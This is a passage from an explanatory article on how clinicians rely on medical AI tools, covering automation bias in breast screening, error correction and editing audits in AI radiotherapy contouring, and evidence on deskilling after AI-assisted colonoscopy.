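Under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown, the experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The AI's estimate led experts to abandon a correct judgement about the 25% threshold in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

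Deciding before they saw the AI's answer did little to keep radiologists from anchoring on it in an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they recorded their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

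Both rates fell by about half when the software also showed a heatmap of the areas its rating was based on. However, the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, after the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists sometimes changed a rating because the AI highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it over their own judgement. A changed rating is therefore not always a sign of bias. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason, which is more worrying because they had become surer without seeing anything new.

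### Stockholm: when radiologists dismiss the AI

In real screening, radiologists can also rely on AI too little. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared these decisions by which of the three had flagged the examination.

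| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

In the discussion, the group recalled three times as many women flagged by only one radiologist as women flagged by only the AI, but found half as many cancers among them. The group also recalled women more often when a second radiologist agreed with the first than when the AI did, although the AI's agreement was much stronger evidence of cancer.

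A high share of cancers among the women recalled does not by itself prove under-reliance. If an AI flags 1,000 women, of whom 20 have obvious tumours and 980 are healthy, a group that recalls only those 20 finds cancer in all of them and misses none. Judging under-reliance in Stockholm requires knowing how many cancers there were among the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and whom the group did not recall. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for these cancers by counting interval cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

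They also suggested that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so the low recall rate need not reflect distrust. That would explain the decisions but not justify them, because a cancer that is hard to see still needs treatment, and the chance to catch one is a large part of the reason for adding an AI. Given the 22% yield, recalling somewhat more of these women would probably have found more cancers, although nobody can say how many.

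There is firmer evidence that the group gave too much weight to human flags, because the outcome of those recalls is known. It recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and only 18 had cancer. The group should still not dismiss such flags, because the AI missed all 18 cancers. The radiologists found them by reading independently, which automation bias undermines.

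Radiologists followed the AI too readily in Cologne and Milan but not readily enough in Stockholm because they faced different decisions. In the experiments, one person saw the AI's suggestion and had to choose a category. In Stockholm, when only the AI flagged an examination, two radiologists had already judged it normal, and only about 1% of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis. People who see that many apparent false alarms learn to discount them. Taib's readers also coped well with wrong flags, so it is quite possible for the same radiologist to pay too little attention to the AI's flags and too much to their absence.

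Sossavi and colleagues found a similar distrust when radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks. The odds that they would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. But they also dismissed 13 correct detections by the AI and, the study's counts imply, none by a person. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the share of readings they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

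### What appropriate reliance requires

Asking radiologists how much they trust an AI, or counting how often they agree with it, doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. In an invented example, two radiologists each disagree with the AI on 100 mammograms. In each set, the AI is right on 60 and the radiologist on the other 40.

| Radiologist | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Total switches | Errors after switching |
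|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

A and B both defer to the AI 60 times, so a measure of average trust would rate them the same. Yet B makes three times as many errors as A, and would have done just as well without the AI. Training B to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't address the problem, which is that B can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad.

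Average accuracy can hide the same problem. With the AI's help, the pathology experts' mean error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 estimates, they moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, and these changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. Some of the changes would probably have happened without the AI, because people's estimates of the same image vary from day to day. Still, a hospital that looked only at the mean error would have concluded that the AI was helping with these decisions too.

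A radiologist needs some way to judge when an AI is likely to be wrong. The AI's score helps only if the radiologist knows what it means in local patients. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer. A table like Stockholm's would be more useful, because it shows how often women flagged only by the AI, or only by radiologists, turned out to have cancer. The group could then use the same threshold of estimated risk to recall women, whether the AI or a radiologist had raised the concern.

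Radiologists add little as second readers, however accurate the AI is, unless they search the areas it leaves unmarked as carefully as they would without it. A service can test whether they do by including known cancers that the AI missed among other cases and comparing how many of these cancers radiologists find with and without its output.

Pesapane advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI, and argues that hospitals should evaluate the clinician and the AI as a pair. The record would have to include what later happened to each woman to show whether the radiologist or the AI was right, and not just whether the radiologist deferred. Like any record of corrections, it would also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

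## Radiotherapy contours: correcting the AI's errors

A clinician reviewing an AI contour can partly correct an error, whereas a radiologist in breast screening either recalls a woman or doesn't. The hospital's records list even a partly corrected contour as reviewed.

At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, an AI draws up to 11 structures for patients having breast radiotherapy. A radiotherapy technologist corrects the contours of the healthy organs, then a radiation oncologist corrects the target volumes and rechecks the organs. The software adds the margins. Several oncologists and a physicist discuss every new patient's contours and plan at a daily meeting (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model*).

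Reviewers usually scroll through the scan slice by slice, but they don't give every organ equal attention. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) observed two Dutch clinicians who preferred to set priorities by clinical measures such as dose. Clinicians tend to skip the jawbone because errors there rarely matter and they trust the AI to draw bones well. This is a sensible use of time, but it leaves some unedited contours unchecked.

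### How a misplaced line changes the dose

In an invented example, a planner wants to give a bladder tumour 64 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose, and keep a nearby loop of small bowel to 50 Gy or less. The dose falls by 2 Gy per millimetre between the two. The planning software shapes the beams so that the dose has dropped to 50 Gy at the edge of the bowel contour, but the AI has drawn that edge 4 mm too far from the tumour.

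| Bowel contour | Highest bowel dose shown in the plan | Highest dose the bowel receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 Gy | 50 Gy |
| Edge 4 mm too far from the tumour | 50 Gy | 58 Gy |
| Same error, after a reviewer moves the edge back by 1.2 mm | 50 Gy | 55.6 Gy |

The plan shows the same dose in all three cases because the software calculates it from the contour. A physicist who compares the plan with the 50 Gy limit will see nothing wrong. On the far side of the loop, where the dose might fall by only 0.1 Gy per millimetre, the same 4 mm error would change the dose by 0.4 Gy.

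Errors in the target volume are hidden in the same way. If the contour omits a strip of tumour, that strip may lie where the dose is already falling, but the plan still shows full coverage of the contoured target.

### Why a good score can hide a dangerous error

Researchers usually judge an AI contour by comparing it with one that experts drew. The standard measure is the Dice coefficient, which compares volumes:

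*Dice = 2 × the volume inside both contours ÷ (volume of the first + volume of the second)*

It is 1 when the contours coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. A large organ can score well despite a serious error at its edge, because most of its volume lies well inside. Surface Dice ignores the interior and measures the share of the two surfaces that agree within a set tolerance, such as 3 mm:

*surface Dice = (area of the first surface within tolerance of the second + area of the second within tolerance of the first) ÷ total area of both*

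The Hausdorff distance is the largest disagreement between two contours. Software measures the distance from every point on each surface to the nearest point on the other, then takes the largest value. A single stray point can determine the result, so researchers often report the 95th percentile, which leaves out the largest 5% of the distances.

These measures can rank the same contours in opposite orders, as two invented examples show:

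| AI contour | Surface Dice (3 mm tolerance) | Hausdorff distance | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of the surface is exact, 4% is 15 mm out | 0.96 | 15 mm | 0 mm |
| The whole surface is 4 mm out | 0 | 4 mm | 4 mm |

The first contour scores almost perfectly on surface Dice and perfectly on the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, but it could be the more dangerous of the two if its 15 mm error lies next to the tumour. The full Hausdorff distance reveals the error, but it would be just as large if the error were on the far side of the organ, where it might do no harm. *Evaluating the relationship between contouring variability and modelled treatment outcome* points out that similarity measures do not assess clinical impact.

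Averaging over patients also hides errors. Nine perfect contours and one with a surface Dice of 0.5 have an average of 0.95. Some researchers are developing ways to score each part of the surface separately. In *Local Convolutional Dice Similarity (lcDSC)*, Zyryanova, Al-Qaisieh and Nix (2026) report good agreement between their local version of Dice and visual assessment.

### Planted errors in OSAIRIS contours

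OSAIRIS is an open-source AI that outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and the male pelvis. As part of its development into a medical device, Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025), in *OSAIRIS*, tested whether clinicians notice its mistakes. In an experiment they called "Mystery Shopping", they planted errors in the AI's contours and gave the contours to clinicians to edit.

Editing removed 72% of the errors for the head and neck and 81% for the prostate. The clinicians also anchored on the AI's contours, and this effect seemed stronger for some organs than for others.

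The remaining errors could add up in head and neck treatment because each plan uses many contours. Suppose a plan needs 20 contours and the AI makes a significant error in 2% of them. That would be 40 errors in every 100 patients. If reviewers removed 72% of these errors, about 11 would remain.

The time saved is a good reason to accept some risk. OSAIRIS saved an average of 5.4 minutes per prostate case (36%) and 30.3 minutes per head and neck case (67%). These figures imply that clinicians needed about 10 minutes instead of 15 for a prostate case, and about 15 instead of 45 for a head and neck case.

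Clinicians also rated contours without knowing whether an expert or the AI had drawn them, and did not rate the experts' contours more highly. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the AI's contours are equally safe, because a smooth, plausible line in the wrong place may get a good rating, particularly if the rater doesn't know the planned dose.

AI contouring can save less time in a clinic than in a trial. In a pilot study at Eindhoven, oncologists took about 17 minutes to check and correct the AI's contours of the breast and four levels of lymph nodes, and 46 minutes to draw them by hand. When Bakx and colleagues timed the checking and correcting in routine care, it took about 31 minutes. One reason was that the oncologists now consulted other scans and surgical and pathology reports, which the pilot had not provided. The extra checking may have reduced the time saved, but it probably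 made the contours safer.

Manual contours are also an imperfect standard. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two experienced oncologists to outline the same 15 patients. The 95th percentile distance between their target volumes averaged 15.9 mm when they drew by hand and 4.7 mm when they edited AI contours. Their Dice score, which measures overlap, rose from 0.78 with manual drawing to 0.89 with editing.

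Yet, at least for the target and the rectum, their edited contours were generally no closer than their manual ones to a reference agreed on by three experts. The AI had made the two oncologists more consistent with each other without making them more accurate. The study included only two oncologists at one hospital, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason for caution about treating consistency as a sign of accuracy.

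### Thirteen physicians and a moving bladder

Because the bladder fills and shifts between treatments, some hospitals redraw the target volume at each session. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice at University Hospital Essen in Germany. AI outlined the bladder and rectum on a new scan. Two algorithms then used those outlines to warp an earlier target volume to fit the new anatomy, and a third method copied the earlier target onto the new scan.

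The researchers picked 13 patches of the target's surface where the two warping algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each patch was close to a landmark, such as a bone, that showed where the contour belonged. Thirteen physicians then corrected the contours in three sessions. They saw each scan once per session, with a different starting contour each time, and did not know which method had produced it.

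In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the contour that started further from the correct position was still further away after the same physician had corrected both. If the starting contour had made no difference, this would have happened about half the time. The physicians moved the worse contour more in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not far enough to bring it as close to the correct position as the other one.

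On average, physicians left 70% of the error uncorrected. The most effective physician removed 57% of it, and the least effective removed none. The abstract of the bladder study gives different figures, with average corrections of 16% to 50%. Either way, physicians on average left at least half of the error. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience removed 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error than less experienced colleagues.

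A consensus contour from all 13 physicians still left 62% of the error, which was not a significant improvement. A consensus can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all stayed too close to the AI's contour. A second reviewer who starts from that contour may therefore add less protection than a hospital expects.

Physicians may have moved the lines so little because they couldn't see where the edge belonged. The target included tissue that might contain microscopic cancer, and that tissue has no visible border. But difficult images alone can't explain the result, because each physician saw the same scans with every starting contour.

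This probably accounts for much of the difference from OSAIRIS, where clinicians edited contours of organs with more visible edges. The two studies also used different measures. Constantinou and colleagues reported the share of errors that clinicians removed, while Guberina and colleagues reported how much of the distance remained. If a physician halved every error, half the distance would remain, but no error would count as removed.

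The remaining errors affected the dose in some cases. Guberina and colleagues estimated the effective dose to the strips of target that lay outside the contours. With a 3 mm margin and the worse algorithm's uncorrected contours, 38% of the strips received less than 95% of the prescribed dose. Using the physicians' consensus contours reduced this to 23%, and widening the margin to 7 mm reduced it to 8%. A wider margin partly solves the problem, but it exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, which adaptive treatment is supposed to avoid.

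The strips were small (median 1.4% of the target volume), and the researchers chose them because the algorithms disagreed there. Across the rest of the target's surface, the typical disagreement was only 1.8 mm. Errors that fall in different places from day to day would also partly even out over a course of treatment.

Errors that repeat in the same direction would not cancel out over a course of treatment. Åström, Sibolt and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy*, found that AI algorithms consistently drew the bladder target too small, so staff had to adjust the contour to make sure the treatment covered the target. If staff corrected only 30% of the error each time, the same strip of the target could receive too little dose in session after session.

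### Eighteen months of editing at Imperial

These experiments don't show whether clinicians keep checking carefully after months of routine use. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, looked for changes over 18 months at Imperial College Healthcare in London, where about 40 people used the software. Every two months, a script compared the AI's organ contours with the versions clinicians had approved, covering 1,255 patients in total.

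An audit like this has no correct contour to compare with, so its surface Dice measures how much people edited the AI's contour. A score of 1 means that nobody moved any part of the contour by more than the 3 mm tolerance. The script also counted the contours that people left exactly as the AI drew them.

The share of unedited contours rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the average surface Dice rose from 0.87 to 0.97. Mason and colleagues could explain part of the change. After two months, the department began including the neck of the thigh bone in its contours of the femoral head, as the AI already did. After about four months, staff set the software to enlarge the spinal cord by 1 mm. About two months later, the vendor improved the contour that combines the heart with part of the pulmonary artery.

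Without those three structures, the unedited share still rose, from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Most of the change came after the first two months, and editing then levelled off.

For the remaining organs, the average surface Dice stayed about the same throughout. This suggests that clinicians mainly stopped making small edits. If someone stops moving a line by 1 mm, the number of unedited contours goes up, but surface Dice doesn't change because the edit was within the tolerance. If clinicians had often left large errors alone, surface Dice should have risen, unless the AI had started making more large errors.

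Clinicians could still have left rare, large errors uncorrected without noticeably changing the average. Suppose that one contour in 200 has an error covering 20% of its surface. If clinicians stopped correcting these errors, the average surface Dice would rise by only 0.001, but the affected patients could receive the wrong dose.

A change in the mix of patients may also have raised the unedited rate. From the seventh month, the department used different software for simple prostate cases, so those cases left the audit. They had supplied many bladder and rectum contours, and clinicians left only 15% of bladders and 10% of rectums unedited across the whole audit. If these two organs had fallen from 40% to 20% of the contours, the overall unedited rate would have risen by about eight percentage points without any change in how people worked. This can't explain the rise in the first months,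 because the prostate patients were still in the audit then.

### Differences between individual reviewers

An average over 40 people could hide one or two who have stopped checking. Mason and colleagues wanted to examine individuals but could not easily do so with their systems. Other hospitals have done this with smaller teams.

Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues followed four radiographers at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus who edited AI contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024 (*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*). In routine work, the radiographers edited 13 of the 14 structures less than in the commissioning tests, which the centre had run before clinical use. For the brain, one radiographer made corrections similar to those at commissioning, while the other three made fewer.

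Doolan and colleagues showed the team interim results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The radiographer was now editing much more of each contour, with about a third of the surface differing from the AI's version by more than the tolerance, up from a twentieth.

The radiographer clearly changed how they worked, but it is less clear whether the contours improved. Either the radiographer had been approving large errors before the feedback, or the feedback led them to spend time moving lines that were already good enough. A few unusual patients could also have affected the average over only ten days, and the baseline came from an earlier study. Two of the researchers work for Inpictura, which makes the monitoring software.

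Nealon, Han and Kry (2024), in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, found weaker signs of a decline in editing. They analysed contours for 500 head and neck patients and made 150 charts of how five dosimetrists' editing changed over time. Editing fell in 27 of the charts (18%), which they say may reflect automation bias. Ordinary variation between patients could also produce some downward trends. One dosimetrist edited more than the others across all organs, so a department-wide average would partly depend on which dosimetrists were working.

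They also investigated contours whose amount of editing was more than three standard deviations from the average. The share flagged for major edits ranged from 1% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve. Some were edited because the patient was in an unexpected position, and others because a dosimetrist preferred a different style.

### Complacency, agreement or harmless errors

Reviewers may edit less because they have grown complacent, because they now draw organs the way the AI does, or because they have stopped making edits that don't affect the treatment plan. The Imperial users gave the last two reasons, and said the AI followed the guidelines closely, which had made local practice more uniform.

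Independent evidence suggests that some edits are better left out. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* (Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2020) examined a year of head and neck contours at a Dutch hospital. Technologists had moved the lower end of the spinal cord contour by up to 80 mm, partly because they did not consistently follow the guideline. They had also sometimes wrongly included the lips in the contour of the inner cheek. If the AI leads people to stop making such edits, an audit will show less editing even though the contours have improved.

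Other edits may be correct but unimportant. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* compared plans based on edited and unedited organ contours and found no difference in target coverage or organ dose. At Imperial, the AI outlined the whole length of the spinal canal, but staff stopped editing the parts far from the target.

Neither explanation rules out complacency. People's own accounts are weak evidence, because someone who has gradually stopped looking closely may still believe that the AI's contours are good. Mason and colleagues found that editing of bronchus contours fell, which might reflect automation bias, but the audit included only 27 of them. They thought the overall decline was probably a mixture of bias and deliberate choice.

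To separate the explanations, a hospital would need experts to draw a sample of organs from scratch, without seeing the AI's version, both before and after editing declined. It could then compare the approved contours with the experts' and calculate the dose to the organs as the experts had drawn them. Planting errors at intervals, as in the OSAIRIS test, would show directly whether reviewers were missing more of them. The explanations predict different results:

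| Reason for less editing | Gap between approved and expert contours | Dose to expert-drawn organs | Planted errors near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Grows, including near the target | Gets worse in some patients | Reviewers miss more |
| Closer agreement with a good AI | Stays the same or shrinks | No worse | Reviewers catch as many |
| Skipping harmless edits | Grows only where the dose is low or even | No meaningful change | Reviewers catch as many |

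Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023), in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, came close to this design. In tests before clinical use, the AI's rectum contours had a median Dice of 0.87 against existing clinical contours. Once planners began editing the AI's contours, their final versions had a median Dice of 0.98 against the AI's originals, and they left 68% of the rectum slices unchanged. The planners evidently stayed closer to the AI's contours than they would have if they had drawn their own.

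Three expert planners then outlined ten patients from before the AI's introduction and ten from after it. Agreement between the clinical and expert contours rose slightly for the femoral heads (from 0.91 to 0.93) and the bladder (from 0.95 to 0.96). For the rectum it fell from 0.88 to 0.85, but the change was not statistically significant. The maximum doses to the bladder and rectum did not differ significantly either. Abdulkadir and colleagues concluded that automation bias was present but had little harmful effect. Their conclusion is reasonable for typical cases, but ten patients are too few to reveal an occasional large error.

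Colleagues' ratings can also help. In *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) compared five technologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. For each organ, they chose three contours from each technologist: the least edited, the most edited and one in between. All five technologists then judged the contours without knowing who had edited them. A technologist whose three contours all passed would score 3.

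The technologist who edited the left parotid, a salivary gland, significantly less than the others had the lowest score for it, 2.2. This looks like complacency, or at least too little correction. But another technologist edited the mouth cavity more than the others and also scored 2.2, so more editing did not mean better contours. The technologist with the lowest score overall, 1.8, made edits to a different salivary gland that varied widely from place to place. With three contours per person and organ, reviewers can use these scores to decide whose work to check, but not to establish how good it is.

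A hospital that sees editing fall therefore has a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't simply tell staff to edit more, because they could easily meet a target for the number of edits by moving lines that were already right.

### The missing half of the oesophagus

The Imperial audit gave firmer evidence about the software than about the people using it. The average surface Dice for the oesophagus was high, at 0.93 over the 18 months, but the standard deviation of 0.18 meant that some contours had needed much more correction than others. Mason and colleagues examined the low scores and found that the AI occasionally outlined only the lower part of the organ.

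This happened in five of 11 patients in one two-month period, and the department reported the fault to the vendor. In all the outlying cases the audit identified, either clinicians had corrected the contour or the problem had no clinical impact.

A clinician who extended an oesophagus contour that the AI had drawn too short might reasonably have taken the error for a one-off. With around 40 users, five different people could easily have made the five such corrections over two months. Pooling the edits made the pattern visible. In the same way, Brouwer and colleagues noticed repeated edits to one part of the jawbone and found an error, since fixed, that was deleting small pieces of the AI's contours.

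The audit also flagged patients with unusual anatomy or scans, including one with transplanted kidneys and another whose scan had artefacts over a salivary gland. In a few cases the AI's contour was better than the clinician's edit, which shows that a large edit can be a human mistake.

But the audit found the oesophagus fault only because clinicians had lengthened the short contours. If they had approved the contours unchanged, each would have had a surface Dice of 1, the same as a perfect contour. To find errors that everyone has accepted, a hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on the edits, such as comparing the AI's contour with one drawn from scratch or testing whether the organ's length is plausible.

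## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection without AI after using it

In the experiments with mammograms and contours, clinicians checked an AI's output. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed when the AI was off. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of their colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

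### How colonoscopy prevents cancer

Most bowel cancers start as adenomas, and an adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer. During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The endoscopist can usually remove an adenoma during the procedure, using instruments passed through the tube.

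The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is a crude measure, because finding one adenoma counts as much as finding five. But patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy if their endoscopist has a high rate, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality.

Polyp-detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination. When part of the image resembles a polyp (any growth on the lining, including an adenoma), the software draws a box around it, and some systems also make a sound. The endoscopist then takes a closer look. The software can't detect a polyp hidden behind a fold, because the camera doesn't show it. It also raises false alarms over leftover bowel contents and harmless marks on the lining. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 26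 to 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

The software seems to help in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI.

### Three months on each side

The four centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. They introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the appointment date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI. This also applied to diagnostic colonoscopies, which Budzyń and colleagues analysed.

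The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
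| After it | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After it | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000 with a detected adenoma. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

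Only four endoscopists had a higher detection rate afterwards. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall could be due to chance. The researchers caution that many of the endoscopists did too few examinations for their individual results to be reliable.

Assigning AI by date makes the two groups in the second period comparable, but it does not make the two periods comparable, and the main comparison is between them.

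### Other reasons for the fall

Detection may have fallen because the endoscopists were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Rushed endoscopists would inspect the bowel less carefully and miss more adenomas, with or without AI. They would also have withdrawn the camera faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal time.

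The workload may have risen less than the study's count of colonoscopies, which included only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra diagnostic work probably replaced screening that the same endoscopists would otherwise have done.

Because of the suspension, the later patients may also have been different from the earlier ones. If patients from the waiting list were healthier, the endoscopists would have found fewer adenomas without missing any more. The later group was slightly younger (a median of 59 years instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, but it also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for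 37% of patients, so the adjustment could have missed an important difference.

The more serious findings are some evidence against this explanation. Healthier patients should have had fewer cancers and fewer advanced adenomas, the adenomas most likely to become cancer. Yet the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. Less careful inspection fits these results better, because a hurried or distracted endoscopist would probably miss small growths first. But the endoscopists found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, and the confidence interval for the change includes a fall of nearly half.

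The results with AI on don't show whether the endoscopists lost skill. If their own detection had fallen to 22.4% and the AI had added about three points, the rate with AI would have been about 25%. The same rates could also occur if the endoscopists had kept their skill but the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Another candidate is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. It predicts that centres with high rates will fall and centres with low rates will rise. The rates without AI at each centre were:

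| Centre | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as regression to the mean predicts, but they did not rise at the other two, Centres 2 and 4. Regression to the mean could therefore explain the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall. But the falls at Centres 2 and 4 are small enough to be chance, so the case for a general effect depends heavily on the two centres that had the highest rates.

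A seasonal change or some other event that winter could also have lowered the detection rate everywhere. If so, similar centres without AI would have shown the same fall over the same months, but the study included none. A trial could separate the effect of AI from most of these other explanations by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and measuring detection without AI at all centres in the trial.

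The speed of the fall in detection is a reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill. They had graduated from medical school an average of 27.6 years earlier. In the second period, each did an average of 39 of the analysed examinations with AI and 34 without it, plus some that the analysis left out. It is hard to believe that they forgot what an adenoma looks like in that time, especially as they kept practising without AI. If the AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how carefully they looked.

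### Different results in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used the GI Genius system, and after it was removed. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

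The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry uses this share as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

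Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is compatible with a modest loss, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely in this group.

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain the conflicting results. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. An effect on attention could be strong while people are switching between working with and without AI, and fade once they know they won't be using it again.

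The experienced Norwegians may also have been less likely to lose skill. The AI didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on, which suggests that they never relied on it much. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Most late-career doctors had stopped using the software because they found it distracting and of little benefit, whereas in Poland the system came on automatically.

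The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. All the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, so some endoscopists' improvement with experience could have masked a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Endoscopists judged the size of each polyp by eye, so a tendency to round up would affect the results.

Endoscopists in Yokohama, Japan, also worked both with and without AI, and timing can't explain their results. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a hospital there that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI didn't decline over the three years. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of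 at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

This study is the closest comparison with Poland, and its result was in the opposite direction. It doesn't rule out a brief drop in detection in the first few months, or a small loss of skill hidden by three years of ordinary learning. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

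*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), published in *Nature* in June 2026, used the Polish study for the medical part of its case. Lenharo reported that the study showed how quickly AI can erode human abilities, but did not mention the Norwegian trial, published two weeks earlier. Lenharo also cited a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their worry is poor evidence that skills have been lost. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the same Polish one.

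AI may well have made the Polish endoscopists less careful when they worked without it, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. The evidence that they permanently lost skill is even weaker.

### Practice, gaze and attention

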